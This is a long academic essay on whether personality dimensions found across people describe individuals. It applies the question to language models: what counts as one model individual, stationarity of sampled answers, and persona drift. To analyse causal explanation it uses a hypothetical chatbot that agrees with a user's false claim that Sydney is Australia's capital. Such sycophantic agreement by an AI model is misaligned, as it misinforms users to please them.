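Research on mental abilities suggests that noise alone does not explain why a dimension that is prominent across people can be a poor guide to how one person changes. Lundh describes a study in which Florian Schmiedek and colleagues gave 101 young adults nine cognitive tasks on 100 occasions over six months. The strong general factor found across people, known as $g$, was much less prominent within them, and the structure varied a great deal from person to person. The parallel with personality is loose, because test performance is not self-description.

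### A shared structure with personal deviations

More recent studies use experience sampling, in which participants report several times a day on what they are doing and feeling. This produces more data per person than a daily diary. It also lets researchers ask how much each person deviates from a common structure, instead of treating people as either identical or unique.

Chen, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Idiographic Personality Gaussian Process for Psychological Assessment*, asked students to complete a Big Five questionnaire six times a day for three weeks. They obtained 8,770 assessments from 93 students, about 94 each, with 30 items per assessment. Their model gives person $i$ the following covariances among the items, apart from a part that describes change over time:

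$$K_i = WW^{\top} + w_i w_i^{\top} + D$$

$W$ contains the loadings on five factors that everyone shares, estimated from 5,347 other people who each answered once. $w_i$ contains the person's own loadings on one additional factor, and $D$ contains the variance specific to each item. If the five shared factors were enough to describe each person, the middle term would be unnecessary.

A Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model accounts for the data than another, favoured including the middle term by about $e^{10{,}600}$. But the share of answers that the model predicted exactly rose only from 40.3% to 41.7%. With roughly 263,000 answers, even a slight improvement in each prediction adds up to overwhelming evidence. The students certainly deviated from the shared structure, but allowing for the deviations in this way did little to help predict their answers.

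A harder test was to predict a student's answers on one trait from their answers on the other four. The personal term improved the predictions for every trait except extraversion, which suggests that the relations among traits, as well as those among single items, differ from person to person. Chen and colleagues sorted the students into four profiles. In one, extraversion and agreeableness were more closely related than in the population, so these students tended to be warm when they were outgoing. In another, agreeableness and openness were less closely related. The number of profiles means little, because the sorting method, $k$-means clustering, returns as many groups as the researcher requests.

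This model cannot settle the disagreement with Molenaar and Campbell, because its personal term can strengthen or weaken correlations between items but can't remove a shared dimension. Adding $w_i w_i^{\top}$ never lowers the number of dimensions in $WW^{\top}$, so the model would assign at least five factors to a student who had only two. Chen and colleagues gained precision by assuming that everyone has at least the same five factors. Molenaar and Campbell let the number of factors vary, but had to estimate each person's structure from that person's data alone.

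That gain was considerable when Chen and colleagues simulated ten people with 30 occasions each. They measured how far the estimated correlations were from the true ones, on a scale where 0 means that they are proportional. The full model, which has both shared and personal structure, had an average distance of 0.13, compared with 0.26 for a version with only the shared structure and 0.53 for one with only personal structures. The simulation favours the full model because the simulated people did have a shared structure with personal deviations. It still shows that with short records, a completely personal analysis can describe individuals less accurately than a common structure that is partly wrong for all of them.

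Measuring the same people again later can help separate real personal structure from noise, because noise should not recur. Beck and Jackson (2020) did this in *Consistency and Change in Idiographic Personality*, with networks estimated from each person's own reports. *Idiographic Traits*, a review of such work, concludes that people have unique personality structures, which are sensitive to the situations they encounter. The structures are consistent over time for some people but not all. A structure that recurs is a good candidate for a lasting feature of that person, but if it doesn't recur, the person may have changed or the first estimate may have been mostly noise.

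### How far individual correlations spread

Earlier warnings about applying group results to individuals had mostly relied on invented examples. Fisher and colleagues used real data from six existing studies, as Discover Magazine's *Psychology, Neuroscience* pointed out. Five of the studies measured emotions or symptoms, and the sixth measured heart rate and how much it varies with breathing. None of these variables were Big Five scores. The participants included people with depression, anxiety disorders and personality disorders, as well as members of the Dutch public.

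Fisher and colleagues calculated correlations across time for each person. From the same records, they also took one report from each person to form a cross-section, as if they had surveyed everyone once. They repeated this with other reports to get dozens of cross-sections per study. The table shows six of their nine comparisons.

| Pair of variables | Average correlation across people | Average correlation within a person | Standard deviation of individual correlations |
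|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Positive and negative emotion, patients with depression | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0.28 |
| Positive and negative emotion, high arousal, Dutch public | −0.43 | −0.39 | 0.22 |
| Positive and negative emotion, low arousal, Dutch public | −0.66 | −0.46 | 0.21 |

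Fisher and colleagues counted the averages as agreeing in four of the nine comparisons. Even where they agreed, individuals varied widely. Correlations between depressed mood and worry ranged from −0.11 to 0.89, so worry closely followed low mood in some people and was unrelated to it in others. The standard deviation of these correlations was 0.22, three times the roughly 0.07 that chance alone would produce around an average of 0.40 with about 130 reports per person. It hardly fell when Fisher and colleagues removed the carry-over from one report to the next.

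Other parts of their comparison are weaker. They report that group and individual means matched for 14 of 15 variables, but arithmetic nearly guarantees this. If every person reports on every occasion, the average of the people's averages equals the average of the occasions' averages, whether or not the process is ergodic. The two can differ only if some reports are missing or the two calculations use different reports.

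They also report that standard deviations were 3.8 to 13.2 times larger within individuals than between them. For depressed mood, on a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviations were 22.01 within individuals and 2.77 between them. The 2.77 seems to be the spread of the group's average from one occasion to the next. If it were the spread of people on one occasion, it would contradict the covariance identity, under which that spread is at least as large as the typical variation within a person. An average of 78 independent people varies less than a single person by a factor of $\sqrt{78}$, or about 8.8, and the ratios for this sample run from 7.0 to 9.9. So these ratios are not evidence that individuals vary more than populations do.

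Their claim that correlations vary two to four times more among individuals than among groups has a similar problem. The groups are the same people on different occasions, so naturally their correlations are similar. The comparison is useful, though, because it shows that a survey correlation can be very stable and still be far from the correlation within many of the people surveyed.

The first three rows of the table come from a sample that combined 43 patients with 35 healthy people. Patients have higher averages on all these symptoms, which raises the correlations across people, so a sample of the general public might show a smaller gap. Adolf and Fried add that effects within a day can differ from effects between days, and an analysis that mixes the two misdescribes both. For example, someone's worry might follow their mood from one day to the next but not from morning to evening, and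 a single correlation across all the reports would hide that difference. Even with these objections, individuals still differ widely.

### Changing by the hour and still differing on average

The psychologist William Fleeson used the idea of a personality state to explain how questionnaires can distinguish people who change so much. A state has the same content as a trait but lasts only a short time, so someone can be extraverted at lunch and introverted an hour later. In studies he published in 2001, students rated their Big Five states five times a day for two to three weeks, and most of them varied considerably.

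Fleeson describes a trait as the distribution of a person's states. According to *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?*, research by Fleeson and colleagues suggests that everyone eventually goes through the entire range of states. An extravert and an introvert both have talkative and silent hours, but the extravert has more talkative ones. Their distributions overlap heavily but have different centres.

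Hamaker's $\eta_{BX}^2$, the share of variance that comes from stable differences between people, is also known as the intraclass correlation. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites values from 0.18 to 0.33 for Big Five states, so between two thirds and four fifths of the variance lies within people. A single report is therefore a poor guide to someone's trait, but an average of many reports is a good one. If $c$ is the intraclass correlation and a person gives $k$ independent reports, the reliability of the average is

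$$\frac{kc}{1 + (k-1)c}$$

With $c = 0.25$, one report has a reliability of 0.25, ten reports have 0.77, and seventy have 0.96.

People's writing shows a similar split. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) scored online posts on 26 psychological dimensions, using both word lists and a language model. The average intraclass correlation was 0.27, meaning that about 27% of the variation was between writers and 73% was within them. Some of the variation within writers may be scoring error rather than real change. The paper reports that this variation follows the context in ways that earlier research would predict, so it can't all be noise, but much of it still could be. The same caution applies to self-reported states.

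Fleeson's account explains how trait scores can be reliable even when people behave inconsistently from hour to hour. It doesn't show that the Big Five describe the structure of that variation within a person, because a distribution for each trait doesn't specify how the traits vary together, which Chen and colleagues found differs between people.

### The case for studying one person at a time

Gordon Allport, whose dictionary search supplied the raw material for the Big Five, never considered comparisons between people central to the study of personality. In 1937 he defined personality as a "dynamic organization within the individual" that determines how that person adjusts to the environment. He accepted common traits as useful for telling people apart and making predictions, but thought that the true traits were individual. On this view, researchers should first find out what goes together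 in one person's life, without assuming that other people will show a similar pattern.

In a modern version of this argument, Daniel Cervone distinguishes a person's lasting knowledge, such as beliefs about themselves, from their appraisals of the situation they are in. A student who thinks of herself as awkward with strangers but good at explaining things might be silent at parties and talkative in seminars. Her average extraversion would be unremarkable and would not show the pattern that explains her behaviour. Cervone regards dimensions like the Big Five as a way to classify differences across a population, not to describe how this student's personality is organised.

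James Lamiell goes further and calls research on individual differences "much less a *psychology* than a *demography* exploiting a psychological vocabulary". Lundh thinks this is partly wrong, because there can also be psychological knowledge about populations. One of his examples, from the psychologist Jens Asendorpf, is the correlation between anger and happiness. Within a person, it is strongly negative, since few situations make anyone angry and happy at once. Across people, the correlation between average anger and average happiness is only slightly negative, because some people report every emotion more intensely than others do. We can learn from the weak correlation that people differ in emotional intensity, but using it to describe one person's anger would be the ecological fallacy.

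Lundh's answer is convincing, but Lamiell's main complaint still applies wherever researchers commit that fallacy. The drawback of Allport's approach is that if every personality were organised in a wholly different way, psychologists would need a separate theory for each person, and nothing learned about one person would help with the next. The evidence doesn't require them to assume differences that extreme. The pooled structure resembles the Big Five in several samples, and in Chen and colleagues' study, accounting for personal deviations from it improved predictions only slightly. But Chen and colleagues assumed the five shared factors, and analyses without that assumption often found fewer.

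Using trait scores to compare people is easier to justify, as long as the scores are read only as comparisons. Moeller (2022), in *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science*, warns that standardised scores are easy to misread as statements about what someone is like in absolute terms. Her example is obsessive passion, an uncontrollable urge to pursue an activity. Most people reject the items that measure it, so someone can disagree with them and still score above average. Readers can make the same error with a profile across several traits. A person whose standardised score is higher for openness than for agreeableness may have agreed more strongly with the agreeableness items, if most people agree with those items even more strongly than that person does.

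Within these limits, a psychologist can use a good questionnaire to say that a woman is more agreeable than most people her age, and can expect her average agreeableness over the coming weeks to match. But the psychologist would need many reports from her to tell whether five dimensions describe her changes over time better than two do.

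## Whether a factor found across people can explain one individual's behaviour

Even if many reports from one woman showed that five dimensions describe how she changes, the dimensions would not yet explain anything she does, because an explanation has to identify what produced the behaviour. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the chatbot agrees. Someone who has seen its questionnaire scores might say, "It agreed with the user because it is high in agreeableness," but that does not yet identify what produced the agreement.

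If someone says that a chatbot agreed with a user because it is "agreeable", they could mean that it often agrees with people and did so again. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the answer, because frequent agreement is part of what "agreeable" summarises. They could also mean that agreeable respondents agree with users more often than others do, and that the chatbot is one of them, which is a claim about differences between respondents. But most people would probably take the comment to mean that something in the chatbot produced the answer, and that with less of it the chatbot would have been more likely to correct the user.

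### The causal reading of a factor

A factor model can simply summarise correlations. But in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued that researchers who use one to measure something have to assume more. On the causal reading, a latent variable (one that nobody observes directly, such as a factor) exists independently of the test and causes the answers.

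One reason for this reading is that the equation treats a person's answers as depending on the trait. Being dominant, for example, makes someone more inclined to agree with "I would make a good military leader". Socioeconomic status works the other way round. A higher salary raises someone's status but not vice versa, and status need not exist apart from the income, education and neighbourhood it summarises. Psychologists usually model personality traits in the first way, as causes of the answers.

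Another reason is that tests can be wrong. If a test ranks John above Jane in intelligence, psychologists accept that the true order may be the reverse, and they can calculate how probable such a mistake is. The mistake would be impossible if intelligence were just the test score, because the order of the scores would then be the true order.

These reasons explain what psychologists assume when they measure a trait without establishing that the assumption is true. A good statistical fit is weak evidence for it. If people toss several coins and a researcher scores heads as correct answers, the results fit a standard test model perfectly, although they don't reflect any ability. A model with six types of people can also produce the same means and covariances as a model with five continuous factors, so the correlations behind the Big Five can't show whether people vary along five dimensions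 or fall into six types. *Constructed measures and causal inference* adds that a questionnaire score will generally have several causes, and that factor analysis doesn't adequately test whether it has only one.

### From differences between people to one person

Suppose the causal reading is right and agreeableness does cause answers. Borsboom and colleagues argue that it still need not cause any one person's answers:

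1. A cause and its effect must vary together, either in fact or in some alternative that could have happened.
2. People differ in their positions on a factor, and their answers differ accordingly. Differences in the factor can therefore cause differences in the answers.
3. The standard factor model describes many people on one occasion, so each person's own position is a constant. It can't vary together with that person's answers.
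4. Imagining an alternative doesn't help, because the factor model gives the alternative a meaning only through other people. "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" amounts to saying that someone less intelligent than Einstein would have scored lower.
5. The alternative would tell us about Einstein himself only if a less intelligent Einstein would answer as a less intelligent person does. The factor model doesn't contain this assumption, and data from one occasion can't test it.
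6. The factor model therefore supports causal claims about differences between people. A causal claim about one person needs a model of the processes in that person.

Skipping from the second step to a claim about Einstein is a fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts.

Differences in height have the same effect within a person as between people. We can reasonably say that Einstein could have reached the top shelf if he had been taller, because platform shoes would raise his reach just as longer legs raise someone else's. Borsboom and colleagues point out that nobody has shown this equivalence for intelligence, and nobody has shown it for agreeableness either.

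The third step is weaker than it seems. If a thermostat has been set to 20 degrees for years, its setting can't correlate with the room's temperature, because the setting never varies. But it is still the reason the room is at 20 degrees, as anyone can check by turning the dial. A constant can be a cause if changing it would change the effect. The argument therefore depends on the fourth and fifth steps. We know what to change on a thermostat and what will happen when we do, but a factor model doesn't identify anything in Einstein that we could change.

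Borsboom and colleagues also imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. Intelligence is not one of these steps, but it might be a property of how they run, just as power is a real property of an engine without being a step in its cycle. For example, it might be how many numbers Einstein can keep in mind at once. But someone else might reach the same score with a poorer memory and a better strategy.

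A probability estimated from a group may also not hold for each person in it. Suppose people at John's level of intelligence have a 0.70 probability of solving a certain problem. Perhaps each of them has a 70% chance, or 70% of them would always solve it and 30% never would. Testing each person once would give the same results in both cases. To find out which is true of John, a psychologist would have to give him the same problem many times and erase his memory in between, which is impossible. A researcher can easily do the equivalent with a language model by starting a new conversation each time. The researcher would then know the model's own probability of each answer, but not whether anything like a trait produced it.

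### Homogeneous, heterogeneous and irrelevant constructs

Psychologists use the word "construct" for attributes such as intelligence and anxiety. Borsboom and colleagues distinguish three cases, based on what repeated measurements of individuals would show. They use "local" to mean "at the level of the individual".

- A **locally homogeneous** construct has the same structure within every person as it has across people. Arousal may be an example. The dimension on which someone is more alert now than an hour ago could be the same one on which they are more alert than their neighbour.
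- A **locally heterogeneous** construct has a clear structure across people but different structures within different people. Psychological distress might be a single dimension for someone whose symptoms all get worse together, and several dimensions for someone else.
- A **locally irrelevant** construct distinguishes people but doesn't vary within them. General intelligence would be an example if it were perfectly stable.

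In the notation of the factor model, the covariances among one person's answers over time are

$$\Sigma_{W,i} = \Lambda_i \Psi_i \Lambda_i^{\top} + \Theta_i$$

For a locally homogeneous construct, the loadings $\Lambda_i$ are the same for everyone and match those found across people. For a heterogeneous one, the loadings differ from person to person, and the number of factors may differ too. For an irrelevant one, the factor never changes within a person, so $\Psi_i$ is zero and only $\Theta_i$, the variances of unrelated errors, remains. The person's answers to different items would then be uncorrelated over time.

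Borsboom and colleagues note that the students' daily ratings rose and fell together, which seems to contradict the expectation that stable traits like the Big Five are locally irrelevant, meaning constant within each person. The structure of the ratings differed between students, which suggests that the traits are locally heterogeneous for at least some people. But the daily changes are changes in a person's state, and the person's long-run average may still be constant.

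Borsboom and colleagues conclude that locally irrelevant constructs should not explain anyone's behaviour. They suggest that such a construct may be a property of the population that no member has, much as inequality is a property of a country and not of a citizen. That is possible, but the thermostat example shows that a construct's lack of variation within an individual doesn't prove it. If something never changes, repeated measurement can't reveal whether it is a cause. A language model's weights also stay the same from one answer to the next. If they give the model a tendency that is equally strong in every conversation, researchers would have to change the model to learn what the tendency causes, because asking more questions won't show it.

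### Must a cause act within somebody?

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that there is no such thing as a cause that acts only between people. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences*, summarises the objection and replies to it. Weinberger relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from intervening to give it that value. Let $X_{ij}$ be person $i$'s score on test $j$, $\theta_i$ the person's position on the factor $\Theta$ (here a variable, not the error variances), and $\lambda_j$ the loading. If the factor causes the scores, then

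$$E(X_{ij} \mid do(\Theta = \theta_i)) = E(X_{ij} \mid \Theta = \theta_i) = \lambda_j \theta_i$$

where $do$ stands for an intervention. In words, moving people to a position on the factor would give them the expected score of people who are already there. Weinberger argues that a cause in a population must also be a cause in some part of that population, and ultimately in at least one person. If intelligence causes test scores, there must be somebody whose scores would change if we changed that person's intelligence.

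Borsboom answers that there are two ways to change someone's position on a factor. A person either smokes or doesn't, whatever everyone else does, so the only way to intervene on John's smoking is to change John. But a factor score of 1 means only that John is one standard deviation above the population mean, or above 84% of people if the scores are normally distributed. We could lower his score to 0 by making him less intelligent. We could also leave him alone and raise everyone else until the mean is 1, because

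$$\frac{1 - 1}{1} = 0$$

Borsboom compares this to the 2014 Tour de France. Vincenzo Nibali won the yellow jersey because he finished first. If someone else had been faster, he would have finished second and not won it, even if he had ridden exactly the same way.

The reply works for outcomes that are themselves relative, like the jersey. Borsboom accepts that it also requires the test scores to be relative. But a faster rival would not by itself have changed Nibali's finishing time, and the chatbot's answer about Sydney is like that finishing time. If every other chatbot became more agreeable, this one would rank lower but still give the same answer. So Weinberger is right that agreeableness must act within the chatbot if it is to explain the answer.

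Weinberger gives a condition that must hold if a factor is a cause. The condition doesn't show that any factor is a cause, or that a factor that acts in one person acts in everybody. Borsboom finds his own purely relative reading unsatisfying because it makes little sense of work on the genes for intelligence or the neural basis of personality, where researchers look for something inside people.

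### Cars, chess and two disciplines

In 1957 the psychologist Lee Cronbach complained that psychology had split into two disciplines. Experimental psychologists study how treatments affect people and regard the differences between people as noise, while correlational psychologists study those differences. *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom, Kievit, Cervone and Hood, 2009) argues that the split has lasted because the two topics are only loosely connected.

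They imagine two teams of extraterrestrials who study cars. One team takes a few cars apart and finds a fuel system, a cooling system and a transmission. The other surveys thousands of cars and finds that they differ in sportiness, reliability and luxury. Both teams are right, and their findings are related, since sporty cars may well have more cylinders. But sportiness is not a component that the first team could find inside a car.

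A trait is only loosely connected to the processes underlying it because it is multiply realisable, meaning that different mechanisms can produce the same level of it. Chess players with the same rating, for example, may rely on memorised positions or on intuition. A difference in a trait still requires some difference in the underlying processes. Test totals work the same way. Two people with different totals must have answered at least one item differently, but on a test with ten right-or-wrong items, there are 252 ways to get exactly five right.

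A factor can even appear across people when nothing in any one person corresponds to it. Scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, and the usual explanation is general intelligence. *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* mentions another theory, in which separate mental abilities help each other develop. That theory also predicts the positive correlations, but without assuming that people have general intelligence.

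Borsboom and his co-authors conclude that, outside the simplest laboratory tasks, any theory of individual processes is compatible with any theory of differences between people. This is too pessimistic if the theory of individual processes also specifies how people differ in those processes. Borsboom and Jonas Haslbeck show in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* that such a theory can have definite implications for survey results.

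Their most favourable case is the drift-diffusion model, which describes how a person chooses between two answers by gathering evidence until there is enough for one of them. If everyone decides this way but people differ in the model's parameters, their right and wrong answers will follow a standard latent variable model. Each person's position on the latent variable then depends directly on the parameters of their own decision process, so a factor found across people would reflect how each of them decides.

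Borsboom and Haslbeck's main example is a computer model of panic disorder in which a racing heart makes a person feel threatened, which makes the heart race more. How easily this escalates depends on how dangerous the person believes such arousal is and whether they believe they can cope without fleeing. Borsboom and Haslbeck simulated 500 people for four weeks. The simulated people all followed the same rules and differed only in the initial strength of these two beliefs, but that was enough for about 20% of them to develop panic disorder. From the simulation, Borsboom and Haslbeck derived both how arousal and threat follow each other from minute to minute within one person and how five symptoms are associated across people.

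Survey data have helped correct this theory. Under an earlier version, panic attacks always came with persistent worry and avoidance. A large survey then found people who had occasional attacks but no other symptoms, so the researchers added the belief about coping to the theory.

### Two people with the same score

Suppose Ana and Ben both score 42 out of 50 for agreeableness, and both usually give way when someone contradicts them. Ana gives way because she hates conflict, while Ben doesn't mind conflict but distrusts his own memory. The table shows invented numbers for how often each of them gives way.

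| Situation | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disagreement | 80% | 80% |
| The other person welcomes disagreement | 30% | 80% |
| A reference book supports Ana's or Ben's answer | 80% | 30% |

If Ana and Ben both give way more often than most people, it is correct to say that both are more agreeable than most. Differences in agreeableness may even explain why some people give way more often than others. A survey that measured everyone once, in ordinary disagreements, would find no difference between Ana and Ben.

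Weinberger's condition also holds for both of them, because each has something that, if changed, would make them give way less. But that something differs between them, and the word "agreeableness" doesn't identify it. If a friend wanted Ben to stand his ground, assuring him that disagreement was welcome would not help. We could use "because he is agreeable" as shorthand for whatever process is at work in Ben, but Borsboom and colleagues considered this kind of explanation in 2003 and judged that it would be "trivially true, but uninformative".

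Borsboom and Haslbeck's approach does better, because it would turn the two mechanisms into separate theories with different consequences. If most people were like Ana, the people who give way most would tend to be the ones who most dislike conflict. A survey could test this and show which mechanism is more common, but to find out which one Ben has, someone would still have to vary his situation. Real people do differ in this way. In *Causal processes in psychology are heterogeneous*, Bolger, Zee and colleagues use four experiments with repeated measurements to argue that the same treatment affects people differently, and that psychologists wrongly dismiss these differences as error.

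### What a borrowed score can support

The chatbot that agreed about Sydney could resemble Ana, Ben or neither. Its training may have rewarded answers that users liked, or a claim in the prompt may make the same claim more likely in the answer. Suppose the chatbot also scores 42 on the human questionnaire.

The mechanism doesn't matter when comparing a chatbot with people. *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* allows that extraterrestrials who think with a hydraulic system in the left big toe could be placed on the human dimension of intelligence, as long as their levels fit on the same line as ours and behave in the same way. For the chatbot, this extra premise is measurement invariance, which means that a chatbot and a person who are equally agreeable must have the same probability of giving each answer. If the premise fails, the chatbot may still score higher than most people,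 but this wouldn't show that it is more agreeable.

A variable can predict an outcome without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. Godman and Bellander, in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, point out that latent variables predict a great deal about people. Intelligence at age 11, for instance, accounts for 20% to 60% of the variation in school achievement at 16, depending on the subject. They argue that this success leaves open whether the variables correspond to anything within a person.

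A prediction also requires the score and the behaviour to be correlated in the kind of comparison the prediction is about. Predicting which of several chatbots will agree most with users requires a correlation across chatbots, while predicting when a particular chatbot will agree more than usual requires a correlation within that chatbot. Kocielnik and colleagues found almost no correlations within individual chatbots. Their results therefore give little support to predictions about a single chatbot under changing settings, but they don't rule out predictions about which chatbot will agree most.

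Explanation requires the most evidence. "This chatbot agrees with users more than that one because it is more agreeable" is a causal claim about a difference, so it requires evidence that agreeableness accounts for differences among chatbots. The human studies can't provide this, because they included no chatbots. The original sentence, about a single chatbot, is true only if something in that chatbot makes it agree with users and would make it agree less if it were weaker. Researchers can look for such a cause by altering the model's internal activity.

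Even then, "agreeableness" might be the wrong name for the cause. In people, the trait also covers sympathy and cooperation. If weakening the cause made the chatbot less sympathetic and cooperative as well as less inclined to agree about Sydney, the name would fit and the sentence would be true. If it changed only the chatbot's agreement with users, the chatbot would have a narrower tendency to give way. Another chatbot with the same score of 42 would need its own experiment, because the two might differ as Ana and Ben do.

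## What counts as one individual when the subject is a language model

Talking about "this chatbot" and "another chatbot" assumes that we know what counts as one chatbot. This is rarely a problem with people, because each person has one body and one continuous life. But a chatbot like Claude talks to many users at once, usually without access in one conversation to the others, and it can answer as a different character in each. If a researcher collects 100 questionnaires from it, it isn't obvious whether to enter them in Cattell's data box as 100 persons or as one person on 100 occasions.

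Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, asked whether GPT-4 is a single individual whose answers to the same prompt vary somewhat, or whether the probability distribution over its answers is a population, with each draw being the answer of a different individual. Earlier studies had assumed one or the other, and Sühr and colleagues applied both readings to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. To look for a tendency to agree, they compared each model, as one individual, with about a million people. To look for the five factors, they treated 100 completed questionnaires from one model as a sample of 100 respondents.

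Meyer and colleagues treat each of their 56 models as one respondent "in its default state", but they admit that what constitutes a model individual "remains an open question". They cite Sühr and colleagues on this point, along with *Is Machine Psychology here?* (2024), in which Löhn and colleagues discuss requirements for giving human psychological tests to language models. Researchers can't check some of the usual requirements for a test, such as reliability, until they decide what counts as an individual.

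### Five candidates in the data box

The table shows what would count as the persons and occasions in the data box for each of five candidates. The questionnaire items, the box's third side, stay the same.

| Candidate for the individual | Between individuals | Within an individual | One occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Differences between separately trained models | Differences between one model's answers under different prompts | One conversation under one prompt |
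| Deployed product, with its system prompt | Differences between products | Differences between one product's answers to different users and on different dates | One conversation on one date |
| Persona | Differences between characters | Differences between one character's answers in different situations | One conversation in which a model plays the character |
| Conversation | Differences between conversations with the same model | Changes from one turn to the next | One turn |
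| Sampled answer | Differences between draws from the same prompt | None | The only one there is |

The choice matters because it decides whether a given difference counts as between individuals or within one. Suppose a researcher takes several models, gives each of them several system prompts, holds several conversations under each prompt, and draws several answers to the same item at the same point in each conversation. If these sources contribute independently, the variance of the answers is

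$$\sigma^2 = \sigma^2_{\text{weights}} + \sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} + \sigma^2_{\text{conversation}} + \sigma^2_{\text{draw}}$$

Suppose weights, system prompts, conversations and draws contribute 2, 5, 2 and 1 to the variance (invented values). If the weights are the individual, only the 2 is variance between individuals, and the intraclass correlation is 0.2. If each combination of weights and system prompt is an individual, the correlation is 0.7, and if each conversation is an individual, it is 0.9. If every draw is an individual, it is 1.0, but only because no individual answers twice. Two researchers with the same data could therefore report different results, one that the models hardly differ in any stable way and the other that the individuals are very stable.

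Personas don't fit neatly into this sequence, because several models can play the same character. If Claude and GPT-5.4 both play a shy librarian, a researcher has to decide whether to count them as one individual or two.

Language models also allow a kind of repetition that the data box does not include. A researcher can return to the tenth turn of a conversation and draw 100 alternative answers from that point. Doing this with a person would require the memory erasure that Borsboom and colleagues could only imagine. A conversation therefore has two kinds of occasion, later turns and alternative answers at the same turn. Items that vary together across turns may not necessarily vary together across alternative answers.

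### Where philosophers have looked for the individual

Philosophers have recently asked which of these things, if any, has beliefs and desires. David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that Chalmers rejects the weights as a candidate for three reasons: they define an abstract function, they don't change during a conversation, and the model's behaviour varies too much across contexts to fit one coherent character.

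The hardware is no better a candidate for the individual, because computers in different cities may produce successive replies in one conversation, and a single chip works on many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares Chalmers's virtual entity to an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even though machines around the world run it.

Jonathan Birch doubts that even a single conversation is unified enough to count as one individual. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the computation with the next, so the partner that users seem to be talking to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this leaves out most of the connections, because a model stores intermediate results for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. In the 2024 model Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at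 token 101 draws on the previous 100 positions through 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, which gives 64,000 separate links.

These stored results only work with the weights that produced them. Some products switch between a standard model and a reasoning model during a conversation, and the new model then has to process the whole transcript again. Chalmers still counts one individual here, while Beckmann and Butlin count two.

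They also take seriously two candidates based on personas. In one, a new individual begins whenever the persona changes within a conversation. In the other, the individual consists of the mechanisms in a model that produce a particular persona, so the same individual can appear in many conversations. The second proposal works only if a model has a limited number of personas with natural boundaries, and the evidence for such boundaries is still partial.

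There may be no single right count. In *Counting (on) large language models*, Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) object that much of the literature assumes an answer without a framework for counting, and they propose four levels of analysis. Beckmann and Butlin likewise accept that different purposes may call for different units.

We can measure something that has no mind. A bus route has no beliefs, but we can compare its delays with those of other routes and follow them from day to day. We only need to be able to identify the route again and observe it more than once. Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the weights therefore don't prevent us from measuring them. If a model behaves differently across contexts, we can study that as within-individual variation. Chalmers's own candidate is poorly suited to having traits, because a trait is a lasting tendency and most conversations are short.

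### Stationary, but without a life

Stationarity requires an individual's statistics to stay constant over time. Suppose a researcher sends the same item to the same weights again and again, in a new conversation each time and with the same settings. Then the probability of answer $a$ on call $t$ is

$$P(x_t = a) = P(a \mid \text{prompt};\, \theta)$$

The right side doesn't contain $t$, so the mean and variance are the same for every call. The calls are also independent, so the covariance between one answer and the next is zero. Statisticians call such observations exchangeable, which means that putting them in a different order would make no difference to their joint probability. Stationarity then holds almost trivially. ("Almost", because small rounding differences between computers can change the probabilities slightly.)

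Stationarity was an assumption that could have been false for the students who rated themselves daily for 90 days. The order of their days also contained information, since a bad mood on Monday can last until Tuesday. Ninety fresh calls to a model are not moments in a continuing life, and their order contains no information. They would give the same statistics whether they were made over three months or all in the same second.

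If each call counts as an individual, homogeneity also holds, because every call has the same distribution. The population of calls is then ergodic, but because its members are copies. Its ergodicity doesn't justify applying a pattern found across different models to one of them.

Matters are less simple when the prompt varies, as it must if the weights are the individual and researchers want to see how the answers change. Let $\mu(c)$ be a model's average answer in context $c$, and $q(c)$ the share of the calls made in that context. The model's overall mean is

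$$\mu = \sum_c q(c)\,\mu(c)$$

If a model averages 4.5 on a trait with friendly users and 2.5 with hostile ones, its mean is 3.5 for an even mix and 4.3 if 90% of users are friendly. A person's life largely determines which situations the person encounters, so a diary study can sample them as they occur. A model's weights don't determine which situations it is used in, so the researcher has to choose the mix or take it from a product's actual use, and that mix can change over time even if the weights don't.

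### Conversations and updates

Earlier answers carry over within a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Lu and colleagues (2026) with Qwen 3 32B, an open model from 2025. As a user gradually led the model to focus on its own experience, its internal activity moved steadily away from the pattern typical of a helpful assistant. Its average answers to a questionnaire could well shift too, and then the conversation would not be stationary.

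Beckmann and Butlin then tested how the changed persona persists. In a conversation of this kind, they altered the stored results from the model's own earlier turns but left the text unchanged. They asked "who are you?" ten times in each condition. All ten answers described the model as a "ghost in the machine" when the stored results were intact, and as a "language model" when they were altered. This is a preliminary result from one model, but it suggests that a conversation has a past in a sense that a series of fresh calls does not. The next conversation starts without that past unless the product has a memory feature.

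Updates are a problem for the deployed product. A company can change the weights or the system prompt without telling users, and the product keeps its name. Suppose that halfway through a series of calls, an update raises the average answers to two items by one point each. Before and after the update, the answers to the two items are independent. Over the whole series, though, their covariance is

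$$\frac{1 \times 1}{4} = 0.25$$

If each item has a variance of 0.25 within each version, the correlation over the whole series is 0.5. A researcher who didn't know about the update could mistake this for a factor within the model.

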